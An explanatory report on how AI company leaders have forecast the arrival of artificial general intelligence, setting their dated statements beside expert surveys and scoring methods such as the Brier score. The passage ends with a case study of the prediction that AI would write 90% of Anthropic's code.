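# AI Company Leaders' Forecasts of Artificial General Intelligence: Their Calibration and Their Role in Training Investment

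## What is being predicted, and how can a prediction of it be scored?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive or economically valuable work. Several companies are trying to build it, and their leaders regularly make public forecasts, called timelines, of when it will arrive. They also decide how many chips and data centers their companies buy, often well before the companies have the revenue to pay for them. If a leader's date is wrong, the company may spend hundreds of billions of dollars too early, or spend too little and fall behind.

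Company leaders sometimes predict when AGI will arrive and what it will cost in the same sentence. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. (Lockwood quotes the remark on a personal website.) OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, links spending to a forecast more loosely. In *Our principles* (2026), he concedes that "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" looks weird, and justifies it by a belief in universal prosperity, without giving a date. But OpenAI's Charter does tie a promise to a forecast. The company commits to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even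 chance of success in the next two years."

The companies buy compute, which means computing power and the hardware that supplies it. In a training run, large numbers of chips repeatedly adjust one model's internal numbers so that its predictions match the data more closely. Researchers choose the design of that run through experiments, mostly smaller runs that test an idea and whose models nobody releases. Inference means running the finished model for customers or the company's own staff. Much of the hardware can switch between these uses, so a company that orders a data center has made a capital expenditure (spending on a long-lived asset) without yet deciding the size of its next training run. Amodei's "tens of billions" could be the cost of hardware or of one run, and these can differ a great deal because companies use the same chips for many runs.

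The overlap also affects how much a company loses if its predicted date is wrong. Lockwood reports that Amodei expects inference to be millions of times cheaper than training, so the data center that trained a very capable model could then run many copies of it. A company that predicted too early a date would still own machines that could serve customers with lesser models, and its loss would depend on how much those customers paid. Companies plan large runs using scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's prediction error and the compute and data used to train it. Engineers can use these laws to estimate how much a tenfold larger run will lower the error, but they can't derive a date for AGI from that estimate because there is no agreed way to convert prediction error into a measure of AGI.

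### Four targets and their dates

OpenAI defines AGI in its Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." The company does not specify whether "most" refers to tasks, hours or wages, or whether physical work counts. Altman's April 2026 principles keep AGI in the company's mission but do not define it.

Anthropic's leaders prefer the term "powerful AI". In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, such as biology, programming and writing. *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, a short summary of the essay, lists the other properties: the system acts on its own over long periods, uses digital tools, coordinates many copies of itself and works much faster than people. Amodei calls such a system a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".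 It could exist while nurses, cooks and electricians kept their jobs, and whether it would then meet OpenAI's definition depends on how one counts their work.

Surveys of researchers use a stricter standard. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked a smaller group when there would be "full automation of labor", meaning that for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare the 2016 answers with answers from 2022 and 2023. The 2023 survey included 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The table gives the year by which the pooled forecast reached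 a 50% chance.

| Survey | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates for tasks and occupations are so far apart. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do all or nearly all occupations, and the two dates should be close. The researchers point out two differences between the questions. Only respondents to the task question were told to assume that science continues without major disruption, and only respondents to the occupation question were first asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then asked to name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case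 first may well lead people to give later dates.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) offers a different reading, in which full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. Language models drafted the report, which was published by the research organization RAND, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it. This reading would explain a later date, but it does not fit the survey, where both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

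The forecast date also depends on how the question is asked, even when the definition stays the same. Grace and colleagues gave half of their respondents a set of probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half a set of years and asked for probabilities. In 2023, the 50% point for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away for the group that supplied years and 34 years away for the group that supplied probabilities. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

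There is mixed evidence that forecasters give easier targets earlier dates, other things being equal. One would expect them to, and the 2017 paper assumes they do when it compares its results with those of previous surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in 2019 with a looser wording than the 2016 survey, asking when machines would collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The 50% year was 2060, compared with 2058 for the stricter 2016 wording, analyzed by the same method. Zhang and colleagues also asked 49 people from the 2016 survey the strict version again, and this group's answer was 2076. That is 16 years later than the answer to the loose wording in the same 2019 survey, but the group was small and the people were different, so the whole gap can't be attributed to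 wording.

More recent surveys have changed the target again. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts made in April and May 2026 by a standing panel that includes AI scientists, economists, people from industry and superforecasters (generalists with an excellent record on short-range questions). It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and a median year of 2050 if that happens. Superforecasters gave the same probability and a median year of 2047.

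It is easy to misread that as "a 50% chance by 2050". The year is conditional on AGI arriving this century, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The experts' conditional chance reaches 75% in 2065, which makes about 60% overall, so the 50% point falls somewhere between those years. (The calculation is rough, since medians from separate questions do not combine exactly.)

Even the same label can be defined differently. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for "human-level machine intelligence" among people who took an online forecasting survey. There, the term meant AI better than humans at every cognitive task, and the definition didn't mention cost or manual work. The respondents also differed from the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed, so the 17-year gap between 2030 and 2047 can't be attributed to wording alone.

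A single median year also doesn't show how unsure people are. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the task and occupation questions and recommends giving a range, in which the median expert sees a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A chief executive's date for powerful AI and a survey's date for full automation can therefore differ by decades even if the executive and the experts agree about the technology. Some of the disagreement is real, however. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

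### Calibration, sharpness and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If a well-calibrated forecaster makes ten predictions and gives each an 80% chance, about eight should come true. Measuring calibration takes many predictions. If the ten events are independent, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see exactly eight come true only about 30% of the time, and six or fewer about 12% of the time.

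Accuracy is a matter of how close each probability came to what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score: take the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square it, and average over all the predictions. Lower is better. With eight of the ten predictions coming true, the score is

(8 × (0.8 − 1)² + 2 × (0.8 − 0)²) / 10 = (0.32 + 1.28) / 10 = 0.16

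If only five had come true, the score would have been 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% to every question.

Sharpness is how far a forecaster's probabilities are from 50%. If ten of twenty events happen, a forecaster who gave every event 50% is perfectly calibrated. So is one who gave 80% to ten events, eight of which happened, and 20% to the other ten, two of which happened. But the first forecaster's Brier score is 0.25 and the second's is 0.16, where lower is better, and only the second helps people decide which events to prepare for. A leader can avoid being badly wrong about AGI by staying vague, but a vague forecast is useless to anyone deciding what to build.

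### Scoring a date for AGI

A leader who gave 80% to AGI by some deadline and then saw the deadline pass without it would get a Brier score of 0.64 on that question. That score alone can't show that the leader is poorly calibrated, because even a well-calibrated forecaster is wrong on about one in five such predictions. AGI will arrive at most once, so there are no other arrivals to average over. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

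Leaders seldom give a probability such as 80%. In the January essay, Amodei writes that powerful AI could arrive within a year or two, but that it might also be "considerably further out." No outcome would contradict that sentence. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a bolder passage, in which Amodei says that AI "cannot possibly" need more than a few years to surpass people at practically every task. This claim depends on exponential progress continuing, which Amodei calls "not certain". If the few years pass without such AI, one can always say that progress did not continue exponentially.

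"Most likely" can mean either the single likeliest year (the mode) or the year by which the probability reaches half (the median). If someone gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 10% chance for each year after that, the likeliest year is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2030. This person also thinks there is a 75% chance that AGI won't arrive in 2027. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) draws this distinction for *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress, which presented its creators' modal forecast rather than their later median.

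A forecast with a deadline can be hard to score fairly even when its probability is clear. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an event forecast for July 7 that happens on July 14. A confident forecaster gets the same bad score as if the event had never happened, though most people would call the forecast a good one. To address this, they ask each person for three pairs of a year and a probability, then fit a smooth curve to them. The curve gives a probability for every date, so a near miss is penalized only slightly. Leaders' public statements rarely contain enough information to fit such a curve.

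Someone also has to declare that AGI has arrived. OpenAI's definition has no agreed test, and people who accept the definition could still argue for years about whether a given model meets it. The Forecasting Research Institute settles its question by a majority vote of its panel. This guarantees an answer, but it makes the forecast partly a guess about what the panelists will think.

One way around these problems is to score the same people's nearer-term predictions, which can have a number, a deadline and an outside body that publishes the result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026, and anyone can check the answers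 against METR's figures. Todd made similar personal forecasts, including a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. By September the best score was 94%.

A person's record on short-term AI forecasts is good evidence of whether they understand the current pace of progress, but much weaker evidence about AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzed a survey of forecasts for 2025 and found that people who expected AGI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. The later group's slight lead was not statistically significant. Two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still differ by decades on AGI, because they disagree about whether high scores lead to wider effects.

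The other approach is to study how a forecaster's predicted date changes over time, without comparing it to the outcome. This works only if the forecaster is predicting the same event each time, so Zhang and colleagues used the old wording with the people they recontacted. Between 2016 and 2019, that group's predicted date moved from 2062 to 2076, but with 49 people the change was not statistically significant.

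More recently, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive. This is a narrower target than AGI, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance of that before 2029. In November 2026 the whole group changed its forecast to "likely" in 2027, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. The group stated the target, the old and new dates, and the evidence behind the change, so readers can already judge whether a change of that size was reasonable.

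## What dates have AI company leaders given for AGI?

Of the leaders who talk most about AGI, only Shane Legg, a co-founder of the lab that became Google DeepMind, has given roughly the same date for more than a decade. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, has moved his date earlier, while Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has moved his later. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have changed both their dates and what they expect to happen by then.

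The table lists their main statements, along with those of several leaders who expect AGI to take longer. Where someone spoke of "two to three years", the years in brackets are counted from the date of the statement. "Missed" means that the deadline passed and the same person still placed the event in the future. "Untestable" means that the wording gives no way to tell whether the forecast was right.

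| Who and when | Target | Date and any probability | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, December 2011 | Human-level AGI | Mean 2028, likeliest year 2025 | Pending |
| Legg, October 2023 | AGI | 50% by 2028 | Pending |
| Hassabis, May 2023 | Human-level AI | A few years, maybe within a decade (by 2033) | Pending |
| Hassabis, 2025 | All the cognitive abilities of the human mind | About 50% in five to ten years (2030–2035) | Pending |
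| Hassabis, April 2026 | Same | Very likely within five years (by 2031) | Pending |
| Hassabis, June 2026 | Same | Three to five years (2029–2031) | Pending |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Same | Two to three years (2028–2029) | Pending |
| Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence | Possible in "a few thousand days" | Untestable |
| Altman, January 2025 | AGI | During the current US presidential term (by January 2029) | Pending |
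| Altman, February 2026 | More intellectual capacity inside data centers than outside | Possible by the end of 2028 | Untestable |
| Altman, August 2026 | An internal system that Altman would call AGI | By the end of 2026 | Pending |
| Brockman, September 2026 | The "AGI era" | Already beginning | Untestable |
| Amodei, August 2023 | A model that seems like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | Two to three years (2025–2026) | Broadly met, with no agreed test |
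| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Pending |
| Amodei, February 2026 | A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | About 50% in one to three years (by early 2029), 90% within ten | Pending |
| Musk, July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than humans | Less than five years (by mid-2025) | Missed |
| Musk, March 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | Probably by the end of 2025 | Missed |
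| Musk, January 2026 | Same | Possibly by the end of 2026, no later than 2027 | Pending |
| LeCun, March 2024 | Human-level AI | At least a decade, probably much more | Pending |
| LeCun, October 2024 | Same | Several years if not a decade, and not within two years | Two-year part held, unless one counts current models; rest pending |
| Suleyman, December 2024 | AGI | Plausible within up to ten years (by 2034) | Pending |
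| Sutskever, November 2025 | AI that learns as well as a person, then surpasses people | Five to twenty years (2030–2045) | Pending |

### Legg and Hassabis

Legg used to post a forecast on his personal blog at the end of each year. In the 2011 post, *Goodbye 2011, hello 2012*, he kept the previous year's forecast, a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, assuming nothing like a nuclear war intervened. The mean is later than the mode, the most likely year, because a log-normal distribution has a long tail of late dates.

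Legg did not give a median in that post, but one can work it out. In a log-normal distribution, the median is the mean multiplied by the cube root of (mode ÷ mean). If the curve starts at the beginning of 2012, the mean is 16 years away and the mode is 13:

median = 16 × (13 ÷ 16)^(1/3) ≈ 14.9 years

The median falls in December 2026, or in the first half of 2027 if "2028" and "2025" stand for the middle of those years. So in 2011 Legg thought AGI was about as likely as not to exist by now. If it doesn't, that doesn't show his forecast was wrong, because he gave about the same probability to it arriving later or not at all.

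In October 2023 Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. That is only a year or two later than the median implied by the 2011 curve, a small change over twelve years. In late 2025 he gave the same odds for what he called "minimal AGI", a system that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks that people can typically do. He distinguished this from "full AGI", which could also do what exceptional people can, such as devising new theories in physics. The 2011 post used only the phrase "human level", so it's hard to know whether Legg already meant minimal AGI.

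Hassabis sets a higher bar for AGI, which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* describes his proposed "Einstein Test", in which a system trained only on knowledge available up to 1911 would have to derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This is one of the few concrete tests that any leader has offered. However, a system might fail for lack of data, because there is far less text from before 1911 than today's models learn from, and a system that passed might still lack other human abilities.

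Hassabis's dates have come closer over three years. At a Wall Street Journal event in May 2023, he said that human-level AI could be "just a few years" away and might come within a decade (Bove, 2023). In 2025, on The Big Interview, he gave it a "maybe 50% chance" of arriving in the next five to ten years. He also said that DeepMind was "pretty much dead on track" with a mission that was meant to take about 20 years from the company's founding in 2010, which would be until about 2030.

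Hassabis still held that view in January 2026, when he gave a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade in *The Day After AGI*, a World Economic Forum conversation with Amodei in Davos. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report from 澎湃新闻, covers his later forecasts. In April he said that AGI was very likely within five years and that computing power was the biggest bottleneck. In June, at Stanford's business school, he said three to five years, give or take one.

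Between January and April, the deadline barely moved, from the end of 2030 to the spring of 2031, but the stated chance of AGI by then rose from even to "very likely". The change from June to October was smaller than it sounds, because two to three years from October 2026 is late 2028 to late 2029, a period the June forecast already covered with its extra year either way. Still, the middle of the range moved more than a year earlier in four months.

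Hassabis gave the October forecast to Ben Cohen of The Wall Street Journal (InternetUA, *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ*, 2026). "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said. Many reports called him the chief executive of Google DeepMind, but he had given up that post in August, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). His reasons for the change are less clear. 澎湃新闻 attributes it partly to progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also leads, but quotes no remark in which he makes that connection.

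Kanchwala notes that other outlets report different figures for Hassabis's earlier forecasts, including longer windows given at Davos and at a summit in India in February, but all the versions show his timeline getting shorter. Hassabis used to sound more cautious than Legg. On these definitions his forecast is now the bolder of the two, because he expects a system capable of Einstein's work at about the time when Legg gives even odds to a system that can do what people typically do.

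### Altman and Brockman

Altman's most quoted forecast is about superintelligence, which usually means AI far beyond human ability, a higher bar than AGI. The phrase "superintelligence in a few thousand days" comes from his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, though Fortune (2025) reported it together with a blog post from January 2025. Counting from the essay, 2,000 days end in March 2030 and 3,000 days in December 2032. Altman wrote only that superintelligence was possible in that time and that it might take longer, so no date would prove the forecast wrong.

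In the January 2025 post, Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it." In a Bloomberg interview the same month, he suggested that AGI might arrive during the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of a TIME article about the post and the interview.

By then Altman had begun to play down AGI's importance. At a New York Times conference in December 2024, he guessed that AGI would come "sooner than most people in the world think and it will matter much less." The journalist Alex Heath, who covered the remarks for The Verge, saw them as an attempt to lower expectations. Altman also said that the world would carry on much as before after AGI, and that superintelligence would come long afterward. He thought that many of the safety concerns OpenAI had raised would not arise at the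 moment of AGI.

The definition of AGI loosened over the same period. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In a February 2023 essay for OpenAI, Altman described it as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". His *Three Observations*, from February 2025, called AGI a weakly defined term and described it as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. A system could do that and still fall short of the Charter's standard. In August 2025, Altman told CNBC that AGI was not a very useful term.

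Headlines have sometimes made Altman's forecasts sound firmer than they were. In September 2025 he told the newspaper Die Welt that he would be very surprised if, by 2030, there were no "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do" (Fortune, 2025). Such models arguably already exist. In June 2026 Fortune published a new version of the article under the headline *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A reader who saw only the headline and the date could mistake it for a new and much stronger prediction.

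Early in 2026, Altman told Forbes, "We basically have built AGI, or very close to it." He took this back a few days later, saying that he had meant it as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI would still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", according to *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, a short item in The Verge.

At a summit in India in February he turned to superintelligence again, and said that early versions might be only a couple of years away. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* reports the measure he attached to it, that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could sit inside data centers than outside them. Nobody has an accepted way to measure intellectual capacity, let alone to add up a population's. But the year is at least one earlier than the shortest reading of "a few thousand days",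 so Altman had moved superintelligence forward too. By July he was telling a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity," as Fortune (2026) reported. (The singularity is a loose name for the point at which AI starts to change the world too fast for anyone to predict.)

The forecast with the nearest deadline comes from an interview that TIME published on August 26, 2026. *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026) reports that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system that Altman would call AGI. This is about two years earlier than the presidential-term forecast, and the target is different. The system only has to exist inside OpenAI, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, for example, requires one that customers can buy. Altman also decides whether the system qualifies. If he announces in December that one does, the forecast will have come true by his definition,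 but people who use another definition will have learned little.

The summary in the same article's Russian translation, ИноСМИ's *Open AI приблизила революцию в ИИ. Но следующий шаг будет очень рискованным* (2026), also has OpenAI saying that it is 80% of the way to AGI. This gives neither a date nor a probability, since the remaining 20% could take three months or ten years. Without a definition of AGI, nobody can check the 80% figure either.

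Altman was talking about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was about to release. At a preview for customers, he said he expected it to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", and called that "a very AGI-like thing." Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) gives the English wording. In ИноСМИ's translation, he calls it a step toward AGI, which is a slightly different claim because it implies that the model would not yet be AGI.

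Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further when the model came out on September 3, calling it the beginning of the AGI era. When reporters asked whether the model could herald AGI, he answered, "I think it might be about this model," according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). An era can begin without any one system qualifying as AGI, so he stopped short of declaring that OpenAI had built it.

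Brockman explained the hedging in an interview published a day later, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said people have their own definitions of AGI, and it has become "almost this blurry thing." OpenAI had started out expecting a "point in time that everyone agrees that is the AGI", but "it hasn't played out like that at all." His own criterion was whether a system works as one would expect of a real AI, one that can learn, including from its user, and adapt to that person's needs. He did not mind whether the model does this by writing notes to itself in a file or by changing its internal numbers.

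Brockman's criterion concerns how a system learns and adapts, while the Charter's concerns how much work it can do better than people. A modest assistant with a good memory might therefore meet Brockman's criterion but not the Charter's. The interviewer also remarked that the definition of AGI seemed to have finally dropped out of OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. If so, OpenAI has lost one of its few reasons to settle on a precise meaning.

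### Amodei

Amodei's first well-known forecast came in August 2023, when he said on Patel's podcast that in two or three years there might be a model that seemed basically like a generally well-educated human, even after an hour or so of conversation. He did not say that such a model could run a laboratory or replace most workers, so it would be wrong to count the forecast as a failed prediction of AGI. The window closed in August 2026, and most people would probably say that models got there in time, although nobody ran the hour-long test under agreed conditions. Brockman's interviewer took it as obvious that AI had passed the point of talking like a human long ago.

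In October 2024, Amodei began forecasting a more capable AI than he had before. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described "powerful AI" rather than AGI, a term he found imprecise and loaded with science-fiction associations. He wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. At Davos in January 2025, as Kanchwala recalls, he predicted that AI would outdo nearly everyone at nearly everything in two to three years, or between early 2027 and early 2028. That range overlaps with the "2026 or 2027" he gave the same month but runs slightly later.

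Anthropic gave its narrowest forecast in March 2025, when it told the White House in written advice on AI policy that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. The advice described such systems in much the same terms as Amodei's later essay and gave no probability.

Amodei gave probabilities when he spoke to Patel again in February 2026. He was about 90% confident that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would exist within ten years. He also had a hunch, which he put at about fifty-fifty, that it would take only one to three years. These estimates imply a chance of about 50% by early 2029 and about 90% by early 2036, which makes them more useful than his earlier statements.

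It is unclear whether Amodei moved the date later. If Anthropic meant that powerful AI was more likely than not by "late 2026 or early 2027", then his median became about two years later between March 2025 and February 2026. But the document may have given only the most likely date, without mentioning a long tail of later ones, in which case his view may have barely changed. At Davos in January 2026, the moderator asked whether he still stood by 2026 or 2027, and Amodei replied that he didn't think it would turn out to be far off. That suggests a small retreat at most. Early 2027 has not come, so the company's forecast can't yet be judged.

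### Musk

Musk predicts simpler milestones than the other leaders do, and he has changed them less. In July 2020 he told The New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In March 2024 he wrote on X that AI would probably be smarter than any single human "next year", and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. A month later, in an interview with Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, he defined AGI as AI smarter than the smartest human and said he expected it "next year" or within two years.

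The first two deadlines passed in 2025. At Davos in January 2026, Musk said that AI smarter than any human might arrive by the end of that year, and no later than 2027, so he did not think it had arrived already. He could arguably have claimed success, since "smarter" is vague and models could already beat almost everyone on many written tests. The two years he allowed in the Tangen interview ran out in April 2026.

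Musk's forecast for AI smarter than everyone combined moved earlier and then later. In December 2024 he suggested 2027 or 2028, and put the probability by 2030 at about 100%. In January 2026, at Davos, he said 2030 or 2031. Allowing for 2031 is inconsistent with near certainty by 2030, so he had either become less confident or never meant the 100% literally. In October 2025 he also estimated a 10% chance, "and rising", that xAI's planned Grok 5 model would achieve AGI. That estimate is for one model rather than for AGI by a given year, so it is compatible with a high chance that some other system achieves AGI first.

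### Leaders with longer timelines

Yann LeCun is the best-known sceptic among people who have run large AI labs. He won the Turing Award and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, when he left to found his own company. He dislikes the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is specialized, and prefers the term human-level AI. In March 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that reaching human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much more. He argues that language models trained on text lack an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan, and that making them larger will not fix this.

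In October 2024, LeCun shortened his estimate to several years, if not a decade. He took Altman's "few thousand days" to mean roughly 2,000 to 3,000 days, or six to nine years, and concluded that they did not disagree. The difference, he wrote, was that his own distribution had a long tail, because such things almost always take longer. He also ruled out the next year or two.

The comparison understates their disagreement, because Altman was forecasting superintelligence and LeCun only human-level AI. Even so, both had central dates for advanced AI in the early 2030s, though the press treats them as opposites. They mainly disagreed about whether the existing method would get there. LeCun had ruled out human-level AI within two years, a period that ended in October 2026. He was right unless a model such as Astra already counts, and even Brockman did not quite say that it does.

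Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind co-founder, gave a similarly long range in December 2024 as head of Microsoft's AI division. He told The Verge that AGI would not be possible on the chips then arriving but might be plausible within two to five more hardware generations, or up to ten years. He considered more categorical predictions ungrounded. In February 2026 he told the Financial Times that within 12 to 18 months AI would fully automate most tasks of people who work at a computer. He may have become much more optimistic, or he may think that automating office work requires much less than AGI.

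Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, now runs Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only planned product is a safe superintelligent AI. In November 2025 he told Patel that a system able to learn as well as a human, and to become superhuman as a result, was five to twenty years away. He had already raised billions of dollars to build one. His range runs from 2030, a year or so after the dates Hassabis now gives, to 2045, close to the researchers' pooled date of 2047 for machines that can do every task.

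## How did their shorter-term predictions turn out?

Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code within six months came true at his own company about a year late. OpenAI reached its goal of an automated "research intern" on time, by its own measurements. Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 was half right at best, and he worded it too loosely for anyone to prove it wrong. These results roughly fit Todd's overall verdict that company leaders have been slightly too optimistic. Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 is still open, but the progress it implies by now can be compared with the evidence from 2026.

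### 90% of the code

In an interview in March 2025, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of the code "in three to six months", and that in twelve months it might be writing "essentially all" of it. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions. The 90% prediction therefore had until September 2025 to come true. Amodei didn't say whose code he meant or how to measure it, and most of the later dispute comes from those two omissions.

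In September, Amodei said that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code, which left unclear whether his prediction had come true. A month later he told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it works with. Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic. Amodei replied that it was true "on many teams" but "not uniformly". Several news articles reported the first answer without the second.

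Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, disagreed that month in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* From public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees, he estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines that the company's staff merged, which means accepting them into a codebase that colleagues use or that the company deploys. Only a minority of teams were near 90%. The company-wide share would be closer to 90% than to 50% if it included scripts that staff run once and throw away, but people don't usually count those when discussing how much code an engineer has written. Anthropic had published no precise figure, so this outside estimate was the best available.

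Greenblatt also tried to score Amodei's missed prediction, which meant reconstructing a probability from its wording. Someone who says "three to six months" probably has a median of about four and a half months, which might mean a 65% chance of success within six. On that reading, Amodei's Brier score is 0.65² ≈ 0.42, worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would have received. Greenblatt had predicted failure, and claimed a little over one "bit" of credit relative to Amodei. One bit means assigning twice as much probability to what actually happened, so Greenblatt must have put the chance of failure at a little over 70%, compared with the 35% implied by this reading of Amodei's statement.

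Both scores assume that Amodei was talking about Anthropic's own code. Greenblatt considered this the charitable reading, and thought the prediction looked substantially worse if it covered all professional programming. jessicata, a blogger who scores AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong, marked it "False in the relevant sense", arguing that the number of lines is not a relevant measure. One reader replied that lines are a fairly natural measure of code. Someone in the same discussion also questioned whether the Anthropic-only reading is the charitable one, since companies that write routine, repetitive software might rely on AI more than Anthropic does.

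Amodei defended the prediction in February 2026, in Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that it had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic, and called it "a very weak criterion". In his view people had misheard him as saying that companies would soon need 90% fewer software engineers. He described a series of harder milestones:

- AI writes all the lines of code.
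- AI does 90% of an engineer's tasks from start to finish, including testing and writing memos.
- AI does all of today's engineering tasks.
- Demand for engineers falls by 90%.

He is right that the original prediction was only about writing code, and Greenblatt agrees that people often misinterpret him. But this defence doesn't address Greenblatt's objection that Anthropic had missed even the weak criterion.

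Anthropic's later figures suggest that Greenblatt was right. Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026, up from single digits before February 2025, according to 智东西's *即将IPO的大模型巨头，劝你暂停AI研究* (2026), a Chinese news report on a paper Anthropic published in June. If the company-wide share had already reached 90%, Anthropic would presumably have reported that. Its October securities filing said that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

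| Code counted | Date | Share written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code, Anthropic's heaviest users of AI | October 2025 | About 90% (Greenblatt's estimate) |
| Merged code, all of Anthropic | October 2025 | About 50% (Greenblatt's estimate) |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts | October 2025 | Closer to 90% than 50% (Greenblatt's estimate) |
| Merged code, all of Anthropic | May 2026 | Over 80% |
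| Code contributions, all of Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 90% |

If the last two rows measure roughly the same thing, Anthropic passed 90% between 14 and 18 months after Amodei's prediction. Greenblatt, the critic, had guessed 9 to 15 months, so he may also have been slightly too optimistic. Amodei was wrong about the date but right that the share would soon be very high, which many people doubted at the time.

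### Why lines of code say little about productivity

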